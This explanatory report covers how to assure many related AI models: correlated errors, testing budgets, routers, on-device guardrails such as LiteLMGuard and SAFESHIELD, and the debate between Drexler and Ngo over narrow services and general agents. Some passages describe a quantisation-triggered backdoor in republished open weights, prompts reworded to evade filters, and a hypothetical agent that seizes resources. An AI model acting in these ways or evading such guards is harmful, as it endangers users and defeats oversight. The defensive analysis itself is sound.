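The biggest improvement came from giving the model less to do. Wrong-length words disappeared once the words came from a prepared list, because the model no longer had to count. Removing other parts of the answer also helped. If each part independently has an 85% chance of being right, a seven-part answer is entirely right 32% of the time and a two-part answer 72% of the time. Real errors may not be independent, but an answer with fewer parts still has fewer places for them to occur.

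The prescription reader could use this approach by taking drug names and units from fixed lists. Some of the game's other fixes would be dangerous in a hospital. When the model translated the labels in its answer into Portuguese, the game's software ignored the labels and inferred what each part was from its type, treating a short piece of text as the word and a whole number as the difficulty level. That works when every part has a different type. In a prescription for two tablets three times a day, the dose and the frequency are both whole numbers, so the software could swap them. It would be safer to reject the answer and send the prescription to a pharmacist.

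The fallback has to be different too. If the model fails, Palabrita shows a stock hint, such as the number of letters in the word, and the game continues. A hospital can't substitute a stock dose, so the prescription has to wait until a pharmacist reads it.

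## Assuring many models that share ancestors and work together

A company with many specialised models is harder to assure than the hospital with its one prescription reader. Each new task, compression level and type of device can add another version, and test results from one version may not hold for the next.

### How the versions multiply

*Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that builds a small model for a given task and phone. It starts from nine base models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters and can store each at 4, 8 or 16 bits, which gives 27 variants. Two inference engines (programs that run a model on a device) can each use the phone's main processor or its graphics chip, so there are 108 ways to run a model on one phone before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every variant separately for ten tasks would raise that number to 1,080.

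A developer would release only a few of these, but has to find out which ones work. Li and colleagues tried 364 combinations of variant, engine and processor on four Android phones, and 76 of them failed to run. The model's file size would have predicted 35 of these failures. The other 41 had causes that don't appear on a specification sheet, such as gaps in the graphics driver. The best configuration also differed between phones for 15 of the 18 uses they checked on more than one phone.

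Four phones is a small sample. The Facebook app alone ran on more than ten thousand models of phone and tablet, according to *Machine Learning at Facebook* (2019), which Li and colleagues cite. The figure is seven years old and counts devices rather than versions of an AI model. Many of the devices probably share a chip, which would reduce the number of separate tests. But the chips' peak performance varied by more than a factor of ten, according to the same paper.

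Making new versions is becoming much cheaper than testing them thoroughly. Across all ten tasks, the language model that directs the factory cost $57 to run, and the work took 663 GPU hours. Each task's test set had at most 1,000 examples, so by the rule of three, even a perfect score would have shown only that the error rate was below 0.3%. The factory also used those examples to choose between versions. On three tasks, the chosen model scored about 3.5 points lower on fresh examples, while the untrained model's score hardly changed.

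### Family trees and thinner documentation

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, were derived from one another. One version of IBM's Granite had 146 descendants, in a tree spanning five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised versions and five were fine-tunes. The other 128 descendants all came from two of those fine-tunes. A defect in one early fine-tune could therefore reach a large part of the family.

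*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models that developers have altered in two or more rounds, although a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

The main documentation for a shared model is its model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs. About a third of the models had no card. Models with known relatives nearly always had one, but a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate, since a quantised version's card can refer readers to the parent's, but readers can't learn from a template whether anyone repeated the parent's safety tests.

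Conditions on use can also disappear. In 15% of cases, a child model had a different licence from its parent, and the changes tended to remove restrictions. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence. A company that downloads the child may never learn that the original developer had forbidden certain uses.

The trees are incomplete because they rely on developers to name the parent. Laufer and colleagues also measured family resemblance by comparing models' descriptions, such as their licence, language and task, rather than their behaviour. A company can therefore use a family tree to identify which models to check after someone finds a defect, but it still has to run the checks.

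### Dividing a testing budget

Suppose a company has 200 models and can run 100,000 tests. If it used them all on one model and saw no failures, it could conclude that the model's failure rate is below 0.003%. If it divided them equally, each model would get 500 tests, and seeing no failures would show only that its rate is below 0.6%. Showing that each of the 200 models fails less than once in 10,000 tests would take six million tests. If a pharmacist spent a minute on each test, that would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

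Even the 0.6% limit applies to each model separately. If each of the 200 models failed 0.6% of the time, about ten would still pass all 500 tests. To be 95% confident that the limit holds for all 200 models at once, the company would have to raise it to about 1.7%.

The company can get more from the budget if it only needs to limit its total number of failures and all the models are equally busy. After 100,000 tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the average failure rate across the 200 models is below 0.003%. But the average would still be 0.003% if one model failed 0.6% of the time and the other 199 never failed, so a low average doesn't show that the model a particular customer depends on is reliable.

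An equal division is seldom best. If only two of the models could do serious harm, the company could give them 30,000 tests each and divide the other 40,000 among the remaining 198. Clean results would then put the failure rates of the two dangerous models below 1 in 10,000. The limit for the others would rise to about 1.5%, which may be acceptable for a model that suggests email subject lines.

### Inherited and separate defects

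The company might hope to do better because its models are related. How much this helps depends on whether defects come from the shared base model or arise separately in each version.

Suppose each of the 200 models has a 1% chance of a serious defect. If the defects are independent, the chance that at least one model is faulty is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the only possible defect is one in the base model that every version inherits, either all 200 are faulty or none is, and the chance of any fault is 1%. The expected number of faulty models is two in both cases.

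| Source of defects | Chance that at least one model is faulty | Chance that all 200 are faulty | Expected number of faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in each model | 87% | practically zero | 2 |
| About half inherited, half separate | 64% | 0.5% | 2 |
| All inherited | 1% | 1% | 2 |

A company whose models have separate defects will probably have a faulty model somewhere, but nearly all the others will keep working. If defects are inherited, it will probably have no trouble, but there is a small chance that all its models fail together and none can take over. A company that could cope with two faulty models but not with 200 should prefer separate defects, even though it will almost certainly have some.

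The source of defects also determines what a sample can show about the remaining models. Suppose the company examines 20 of the models thoroughly enough to notice any defect, and finds none. If all defects are inherited, the other 180 have none either, but if defects arise separately in each model, there is still an 84% chance that at least one of the 180 is faulty.

Real families will be somewhere in between. Some versions will inherit a flaw from the base model, fine-tuning will remove it from others, and a few will have new flaws. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals that worked in the original. A defect in the base model is therefore a good reason to check every descendant, but a clean result for the base model doesn't show that its descendants are safe.

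### Evidence of shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

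Random choice may be too low a baseline. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, two models could both choose it even if they had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others.

Common ancestry explains only part of the agreement. On the first leaderboard, models from different companies and with different architectures still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often. As models improve, their mistakes may therefore become more alike, even when different companies make them.

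Two other studies compared models from the same family with models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 language models on exam questions. The table shows the correlation between two models' results, where 1 means they got exactly the same questions right and wrong and 0 means no relationship.

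| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (*Hidden Clones*) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Mixture of easier exams (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder exam (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, but errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families.

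So buying a second model from another company gives some protection against shared mistakes, though much less than if the models were independent. These studies may understate the problem for a company with 200 fine-tunes of one base model, because most of the related models they compared were separate models from the same developer. Kim and colleagues found two closely related Llama models that agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9%, although they knew of no published connection between the two. The evidence covers only wrong answers to exam questions, and failures to refuse dangerous requests may follow a different pattern.

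### Votes, backups and rejected applicants

Shared mistakes weaken any safeguard that relies on a second opinion. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the estimates from teams of 30 copies of the same model, which reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been random around the right answer, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Letting the copies debate made them agree much more but left the shared error almost unchanged.

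Different models can also make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but majority voting provided no way to identify it. Shared mistakes probably don't fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, since the vote also gave the weakest models as much influence as the best one.

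Chen proves that a company can't judge its backup models only by measuring how often each pair fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three fail the first question, and only one model fails each of the others, a different one each time. In another case, no model fails the first question, and a different pair fails each of the others. In both cases, every model fails two questions and every pair fails together on one. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

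When all the models get a problem wrong, a vote or router that picks one of their answers will also be wrong. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Calculations based on pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. Even so, a company that relied on the pairwise figures would probably have overestimated its protection.

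Shared judgements can also harm people when each organisation uses only one model. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so that figure doesn't measure unfair rejections. But an audit of one employer's model could not reveal that the same people were being turned away by every employer.

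### What to test once and what to repeat

Some results carry over between versions. Li and colleagues measured speed, memory use and energy use once for each phone and reused the measurements for every task, because these depend on the model's size and format and hardly at all on what it has learned.

Accuracy depends more on the exact file and engine than on whether the model runs on a server or a phone. Li and colleagues compressed the same fine-tuned model of 360 million parameters to 4 bits in several ways and asked it to sort requests into 151 categories. It scored 0.767 in one engine's format and 0.659 in another's default format, although a developer could describe both as the same model at 4 bits. Moving a finished file from a server to one recent phone changed scores by at most 0.016 across ten tasks, about as much as they vary between identical training runs. An older phone might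 behave differently, so a spot check would still be sensible.

| What the company tests | Where the result carries over | When to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, memory and energy use | other tasks on the same phone, with the same type of model, format and engine | the phone, format or engine changes |
| Accuracy at the task | other phones running the same file on the same engine, after a spot check | the file or engine changes |
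| Refusals and leftover abilities | nowhere automatically, though results for the base model show what to look for | after each fine-tune or compression |
| Input checks and fallback | other models behind the same software, if they do the same job | the software or the job changes |

A company can sometimes test a compressed copy cheaply by comparing it with the original. When the copy makes an error, either the original makes the same error or the two disagree. Therefore

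copy's error rate ≤ original's error rate + rate at which the two disagree

Suppose the hospital has already shown that its original prescription reader makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 prescriptions. It then gives 30,000 new ones to both the original and a compressed copy. Software can compare the two sets of doses, and a pharmacist needs to look only at the differences. If there are 300, that takes about five hours, instead of 500 hours for the whole set. If none of the 300 is a serious error by the copy, the copy's rate of serious errors is below about 2 in 10,000. (The confidence falls from 95% to at least 90%, because the argument combines two limits.)

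This works only if both models do the same job and give answers that software can compare exactly. It wouldn't help with a model fine-tuned for a new job, or with chatbots that can phrase the same advice in many ways.

Shared mistakes are also a problem when one language model marks another's free-text answers. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. The overrating was particularly large for some models from the judge's own company. A company that uses one member of a model family to mark the others should first have people check a sample of that model's marks.

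### Chains of models

The models in a company may also pass work to one another. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A ten-step job then succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a 100-step job about 37%. For a ten-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

Shared mistakes make a chain of models more reliable but a backup less reliable. If all ten models in the chain fail on the same 1% of requests, the chain succeeds 99% of the time. If two models back each other up and each independently fails 1% of the time, both fail on only one request in 10,000. If they make the same mistakes, the backup adds nothing.

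Correcting errors at each step can make the chain much more reliable. If a checker finds and repairs 80% of the errors at each step, the ten-step chain succeeds about 98% of the time. A checker from the same model family may overlook errors it would have made itself, so ordinary software is preferable where it can do the checking.

A model may also be less reliable in a chain than in testing, because its developer may have tested it on tidy examples, whereas in use it receives the previous model's output. If one model writes 3 April as "3/4" and the next reads that as 4 March, the system can schedule an appointment on the wrong day even though both models passed their own tests.

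Models that are each acceptable on their own can be harmful in combination, so the company has to test the whole system as well as its parts.

### When a router sends a severe case to the wrong model

A router that wrongly sends a request to a small model saves money but can do serious harm.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a year, of which 10,000 are severe, meaning a bad answer could injure someone. The small model gives a harmful answer to 5% of severe requests and the large model to 0.1%. A router is meant to send severe requests to the large model and the rest to the small one, and it chooses correctly 99% of the time.

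| Where the router's 10,000 mistakes fall | Severe requests sent to the small model | Harmful answers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all requests | 100 | about 15 |
| Entirely on severe requests | 10,000 | 500 |

Both routers are 99% accurate, but one causes more than thirty times as much harm as the other. The second pattern is extreme, but a router could come close to it if severe requests look like routine ones. A message such as "still a bit dizzy, should I take the second tablet?" is short and simply worded, so a router trained to detect difficult questions might well send it to the small model.

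Predicting which model will be right is difficult. Chen tried four routers on exam questions with a pool of 15 models. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but the best router achieved only about 9% of that gain, which could easily have been luck. These routers were choosing between mostly strong models to improve accuracy, so the result doesn't rule out using routers to save money. The severity of a mistake may be easier to detect than the difficulty of a request when the severity depends on an action, because software can check whether a request would issue a refund or change a dose.

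### RADE's limits on severe failures

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE), a way to include severity when comparing whole systems. The paper describes the method as conceptual and reports no experiments with it.

RADE first gives a system's average net value per request:

U − λ(C + ΣpₖLₖ)

U is the value of the requests the system completes correctly, and C is the cost of computing, retries and human review. For each kind of failure k whose damage can reasonably be priced, such as a refund issued by mistake, pₖ is the probability of the failure and Lₖ is the damage. λ converts costs into the same units as value.

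This sum excludes severe failures. Each has a fixed limit instead, pₖ ≤ εₖ, and Abbas and colleagues compare net values only among systems that meet every limit. Without this rule, savings on enough routine requests could outweigh an injury.

In the example above, the operator might allow at most 20 harmful answers to severe requests in every million requests of all kinds. The first router meets this limit, with about 15 harmful answers, but the second fails it, however much money it saves. To meet it, a router can send at most about 200 of the 10,000 severe requests to the small model.

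If the limit were five, no router could meet it, because the large model alone would give ten harmful answers. The system would have to escalate requests, or pass them to something more reliable, such as a person. Reviewers checking all 10,000 severe requests would see about 27 a day, and would have to stop at least half of the harmful answers even if the routing were perfect.

Abbas and colleagues argue that escalation should also be possible after a model has answered, for instance when a checker is uncertain or the documents it relies on conflict. They warn that a system near the limit of its computing capacity may switch off its checker during a busy period. The operator should therefore test escalation at peak load, including whether enough reviewers are available.

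Testing severe requests separately makes the limit much easier to check. Twenty harmful answers in a million requests is 0.002%, which would take 150,000 clean tests on a random sample of all requests to check. The same limit is 0.2% of the severe requests, so 1,500 clean tests on a random sample of those would be enough. The operator has to run these tests through the whole system, including the router. It also needs a reliable way to identify severe requests, since any it misses will be left out of the sample.

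Setting the limits takes judgement, and an operator has an interest in making them loose. Abbas and colleagues recommend that regulators, independent experts or the people at risk help set them, and that operators publish their reasons. They also want the limits to hold for each affected group, because a low average failure rate can hide a high one among, say, speakers of one language.

Every update to a model, router or checker can change which requests the system escalates. A company that updates each of 200 models twice a year has more than one update to check per day on average. Abbas and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of test requests and measuring how often the category of outcome, such as answering, declining or escalating, changes between versions. Someone has to look at each change, because it may be an improvement. The measure also misses changes within a category. If an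 update makes the prescription reader enter 50 mg where it used to enter 5 mg, the outcome is still "answer", and the hospital would notice only by comparing the doses.

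## Oversight of models that run on the user's own device

A developer whose model runs on customers' phones usually can't see the model's answers, so the developer may never find out that an update made them worse.

### One request by two routes

Suppose someone asks a chat app to write a text message that appears to come from a bank and asks for a password. If the app uses a hosted model, the request reaches the provider's servers under an account. The provider can filter the request before it reaches the model, filter the answer before it reaches the user, and keep a record of both. A single request might come from someone preparing a fraud-awareness course, but 300 in an hour from one account are more suspicious. Software can detect that pattern, and the provider can then suspend the account. If the filter missed the early requests, the provider can update it for every user that afternoon.

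When a model runs on a phone, filters can still check its inputs and outputs. But any record stays in the phone's storage, nobody compares it with requests from other phones, and there may be no account to suspend. The phone's speed may be the only limit on how much text the model can produce. One 3-billion-parameter model ran at 14 tokens per second on an iPhone. At that speed, a 200-token message takes about 14 seconds, so one phone could in theory produce about 6,000 a day.

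How much control remains depends on who manages the model. The model may come with the operating system or inside an app, or the user may have downloaded it as a file.

| | Hosted | Part of the operating system | Inside an app | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | provider | app developer, if the app uploads them | app developer, if the app uploads them | user |
| Filters | provider | phone's software maker and app developer | app developer | user, if they install any |
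| Spotting repeated abuse | across all accounts | only from what an app uploads | only from what the app uploads | nobody |
| Correction | next request | next system update | next app update | user replaces the file |
| Withdrawal | immediate | next system update | no new downloads, but installed copies remain until an update | impossible |

An app developer can recover much of the oversight in the first column by uploading every prompt to its own server, but its users then lose most of the privacy of running the model on their own device.

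### Apple's and Google's controls

Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) describes the filters, or guardrails, around the model built into iOS. The filters check the app's standing instructions, the user's prompt and any calls to other software. They also check the model's output, in case someone worded a prompt to get past the first check. When a filter blocks something, the app receives an error, and its developer has to decide what to tell the user.

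Apple says developers remain responsible for their own apps. In one of its examples, an app invents bagel flavours, and the developer should add an allergy warning because a general filter wouldn't be expected to block a bagel with nuts. Apple also advises developers never to put a user's text into the standing instructions, because it trained the model to follow those instructions over prompts. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a licence clause that requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" and follow Apple's acceptable-use rules.

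Corrections to the model arrive with system updates. In February 2026, Apple told developers that the model would change when a user moved to iOS 26.4. It advised them to retest their prompts and, if necessary, maintain separate prompts for each version. An app developer therefore can't keep the model unchanged for years, as a bank with its own copy of the weights can. While only some users have updated, the developer has two models to test.

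The same release included guardrails meant to block fewer harmless requests, but mistakes continued. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer using iOS 27 complained that the filter had blocked a harmless sporting name. Apple relies partly on developers to find such cases. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee asked developers to send in wrongly blocked prompts, which could reveal problems that the company's own tests miss.

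The on-device model has no usage limit, according to an Apple engineer in *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, whereas only developers who meet certain criteria can use Apple's server models. However, Apple's usage terms say its AI features may be subject to limits. Limits on a hosted service mainly control costs, but they also slow down anyone trying to produce fraudulent messages in bulk.

Android manages Google's Gemini Nano in a similar way. A system service called AICore installs and updates the model, and, according to Google's developer documentation, each app has a quota for using it.

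According to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*, apps can use the same Apple framework to call both on-device models and cloud models such as Claude and Gemini. An auditor therefore can't assume that an app built with the framework keeps its requests on the phone.

### LiteLMGuard

A developer that puts its own model in an app also has to supply the filters. One option is to add a separate model, called a guard model, that checks requests or answers. A guard model is especially useful when compression has weakened the main model's refusals.

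The guard has to share the phone's memory with the model it protects. A guard with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, more than twice as much as a 3-billion-parameter chat model at the same precision. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier with only 15 million parameters, which would need about 60 MB at 32 bits per parameter. The classifier reads the prompt and determines whether the chat model should answer. On three phones, this took 135 milliseconds on average and 480 at most, which is short compared with the seconds a phone needs to generate a reply.

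The researchers trained the classifier on 2,440 prompts generated by GPT-4o, covering 61 kinds of harm. According to GPT-4o's output, half were questions it could answer and half were questions it couldn't. The classifier was right on 97.75% of the test prompts. The published rates correspond to 7 errors among 240 prompts of one kind and 4 among 248 of the other, but the paper doesn't specify which kind was answerable. The false-alarm rate could therefore be either 2.9% or 1.6%, and the miss rate would be the other figure. At either false-alarm rate, someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would be wrongly blocked about once a day. Everyday prompts may cause fewer false alarms, because the test prompts all concerned sensitive subjects.

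Nakka and colleagues then tested the guard with seven chat models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters, using 170 harmful requests from two other collections. They sent each request plainly and in two forms designed to get round refusals. Without the guard, three of the models gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of the plain requests. The guard reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average and classified 94% of the prompts correctly. But every prompt was harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence of how often the guard misses harmful prompts, but the test did not measure how often it blocks harmless ones.

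The guard is meant to counter an attacker who alters an open-weight model so that it behaves well at full precision but badly after quantisation, then republishes it for people to download. A separate guard is a sensible defence because it doesn't depend on the altered model. But in the researchers' scenario, the phone's owner gradually starts looking for harmful information after noticing that the model refuses nothing. That owner can switch off the guard or open the same model in another app. The guard offers more protection to someone who doesn't want harmful answers, or to a child whose parent has locked the settings.

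LiteLMGuard checks only prompts, so it also can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless question. A model with emergent misalignment can give such an answer, and so can a model that gets a drug dose wrong.

### SAFESHIELD

SAFESHIELD, from Zhou and colleagues, checks answers as well as requests. It makes four safety decisions: whether to admit a request, which handling instructions apply to it, whether any retrieved documents are relevant enough to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. If a request suggests a risk of self-harm, for example, the handling instructions can direct the chat model to respond accordingly.

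For the first decision, the software compares the request with a list of harmless patterns and admits any match immediately. It checks other requests against rules for harmful ones and runs a small model that detects attempts at manipulation. The list is meant to reduce false alarms, but an attacker who learns the patterns could imitate them.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system around a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They compared it with the model alone and with NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit.

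| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 89.5% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1 in 1,000 of 100,000 requests, SAFESHIELD would stop 88 of the 100 harmful ones, 19 more than Qwen alone. It would also block about 10,500 harmless requests, roughly 9,000 more than Qwen alone. Many users would probably switch such a system off. (The calculation assumes that ordinary requests set off the checks as often as the harmless test prompts did.)

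On HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.25% of the time with SAFESHIELD and 15.75% without it. Removing the input checks raised the rate to 6.75%. Removing the output checks made no difference, because the input checks had already stopped nearly everything. In the researchers' own set of 600 scenarios, the system correctly handled only 70% of the cases designed to test the output checks. It often failed on answers that called for a value judgement, such as comparisons between protected groups.

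The software also has to act on the results of its checks. In another experiment, it recorded its decisions to reject requests but let the requests continue, and the share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

The average delay on HarmBench was 297 milliseconds, but ordinary use may differ because most of those requests never reached the chat model. A harmless question about the capital of France took 917 milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues report no phone tests or memory figures. One output check may be especially slow on a phone because it generates several more versions of the answer, five in one test, to see whether they agree. If a phone takes eight seconds to write a short reply, five more would add 40 seconds.

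SAFESHIELD also keeps what Zhou and colleagues call a Decision Trace, a record of each decision and the rule or evidence behind it. An investigator could use this to find where a failure began, although nobody has yet tested how useful auditors find it. The trace also includes the user's prompt, so on a phone it would hold everything the user had asked, and only someone with access to the phone could investigate.

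### An offline assistant for trauma

This conflict between privacy and detecting failures is hardest to resolve when conversations are very sensitive. *MindGap* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant for people with post-traumatic stress disorder that would run entirely on the patient's phone. In daily sessions of five to ten minutes, a fine-tuned model with 2 to 7 billion parameters would describe scenes related to the trauma, starting with mild ones, and help the patient notice their first feeling before it grows into panic. Nobody has tested this on patients, and the veteran in the paper's detailed case study is invented.

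The model that talks to the patient would also judge how distressed they are. If distress is too high, the app should return to a milder scene, offer a grounding exercise or show the patient how to contact a clinician. But if a patient types "I don't feel anything", which can be a sign of dissociation, and the model interprets it as calm, the app might move on to a more upsetting scene.

The patient may not realise that the app made a mistake, and nobody else would see it because no data leave the phone. The design includes a monthly summary that the patient can choose to share with a clinician. It lists the number of sessions, trends in distress and the kinds of scene that caused most distress, but leaves out the conversations. The summary also relies partly on the model's own classifications, so the session with the mistake could appear as progress. A patient who gives up after a frightening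 session may never send a summary.

If this failure happened in one session in 1,000, a patient practising daily would experience it about once every three years. Among 1,000 such patients, it would happen about 30 times a month. The operator of a hosted service might find the pattern within weeks if it reviewed its records. With an offline app, the 30 failures would be on different phones, and any one clinician would probably see no more than one or two.

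Keeping the conversations on phones still has substantial benefits. Someone who breaks into a hosted service might obtain every patient's account of their trauma, while a thief who steals a phone gets at most one, which MindGap would encrypt. Patients may also be more honest if they know that nobody else can read what they type. A server failure can't cut off every patient at once, though a faulty update could still affect them all. Bandara and colleagues add that US military and veterans' health rules restrict sending mental-health data to outside servers. If unmonitored assistants weren't available, some patients might have no assistant at all.

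### Finding and fixing failures without reading conversations

The simplest compromise is an opt-in report, in which the patient presses a button and chooses which part of a conversation to send. This gives the developer real examples, but only of failures that patients noticed and were willing to share. If patients reported one failure in 20, the developer would receive reports of one or two of the 30 failures each month.

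Opt-in reports are also biased towards cases where the filter was too strict. A developer has a reason to report that it blocked a harmless sporting name, but someone who asked for a fake bank message and got one has no reason to report it. A company that adjusted its filter mainly in response to reports would probably make it too lenient.

Aggregate statistics can cover people who would never send a report. In a method called randomised response, each phone answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the app entered crisis mode that day. The phone first makes a virtual coin toss. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it tosses again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" from one phone therefore reveals little about its owner. If p is the true share of phones with a crisis and y is the share that send "yes", then

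y = 1/4 + p/2, so p = 2y − 1/2

When crises are rare, the margin of error on p, the share of phones affected, is about 1.7/√n for n phones. This is 5.4 percentage points with 1,000 phones and 0.17 points with a million. Detecting an event that affects 1 phone in 10,000 would take nearly 300 million phones. Other methods need far fewer phones because they add random noise only once, to the total, but they require a trustworthy way to add up the true answers.

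Such statistics could reveal a sudden rise in crashes or blocked answers after an update. They would omit any crisis that the model failed to recognise, because the phone would report no crisis. If phones entered crisis mode less often after an update, the patients might be doing better or the new model might be missing more crises.

Once a developer knows about a failure, it can send out an update with a digital signature, which lets the phone check that the file came from the developer and hasn't been altered since. If the app checks the signature, this would also expose an altered copy of a model that someone had republished under the original developer's name. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, since a developer can sign an unsafe model too. Even where the law requires a company to supply updates, a phone won't receive them while it is offline.

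An expiry date limits how long an old version can stay in use. If the app needs new permission every 30 days, the developer can withhold it from a faulty model, which will then stop working on every phone within 30 days. The phone has to connect once a month but doesn't have to send any conversations. Apple's licence has a similar effect on developers who adapt its model. They must keep their adapters compatible with the current version, or their apps may stop working with the latest operating system.

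Expiry dates don't detect failures, and anyone running open weights can use software that ignores both expiry dates and signatures. Expiry dates can also harm the people they are meant to protect, because a veteran who is offline for five weeks would lose the assistant even if nothing was wrong with it. The app could reduce that harm by keeping its grounding exercises and the clinician's phone number available after the model expires, since neither needs the model.

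## Whether narrow systems are safer by design

Some researchers and companies argue that the safest way to build very capable AI is to keep each system narrow. "Safer" could mean that a narrow system has fewer abilities, is less likely to pursue goals of its own, is easier to understand, or does less damage when it fails. A system can be safe in some of these ways but not others. For example, the software that opens a dam's floodgates can do only one thing, has no goals and may be simple enough for one engineer to check, but its failure could still flood a town.

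### Drexler's argument for many services

People who worried about advanced AI in the 2010s mostly imagined a single agent that would pursue long-term goals in the world and keep improving itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that the same breadth of capability could come from many services, each doing a bounded job.

He starts by observing that engineers produce AI systems through research and development, and that customers value them for the tasks they perform. If AI can gradually take over every human task, it can also take over the tasks in AI research, such as designing chips or finding better training methods. AI would then speed up its own progress without any single system having to rewrite itself.

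Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. No job needs every skill, so no single system has to have them all. A collection of narrow services is general in this sense because it can develop new services when they are needed. For example, if a city wants software to plan bus routes and none exists, the services that develop other services can build and test it.

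The parts can also stay bounded even when they are extremely capable. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, law and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Any computing power it uses for other things makes it slower or more expensive, so Drexler expects strong optimisation to remove abilities the task doesn't need.

A collection of AI services does not have to behave like a single agent. One service can propose a plan while a competing service looks for faults in it, and the customer can consult either. Drexler points out that even a group of perfectly rational agents need not share a goal.

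Drexler concludes that there would be little practical reason to build a self-improving general agent. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. In his alternative, separate systems would model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, while doctors and regulators would still oversee the work.

In slides from a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler calls this account mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. He thinks somebody will probably build a dangerous agent unless others actively prevent it, and that advanced services would make building one easier. He also sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

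### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, responded in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that services would plausibly replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

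Ngo notes that humans are the only known general intelligence and are individuals with open-ended goals. In his report, Drexler warns against comparing AI systems to humans. An animal has to survive and learn from its own experience, whereas a developer can pool data from a million cars, train one driving system and copy it.

Many tasks also don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Drexler can correctly answer that a unified agent has to perform the same subtasks internally, but this doesn't show that people could identify those subtasks or that separating them would be as efficient.

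Ngo expected services that need similar skills to merge, because training each one separately is wasteful. This has largely happened with language models, since one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. Yet companies often use instructions or fine-tuning to give such a model a single job, which is closer to what Drexler described. The model in such a service commonly has much broader abilities than the job requires.

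Even if AI services are developed before AI agents, Ngo thinks the services may turn into something like an agent. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. It might then combine its AI services into a system told to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

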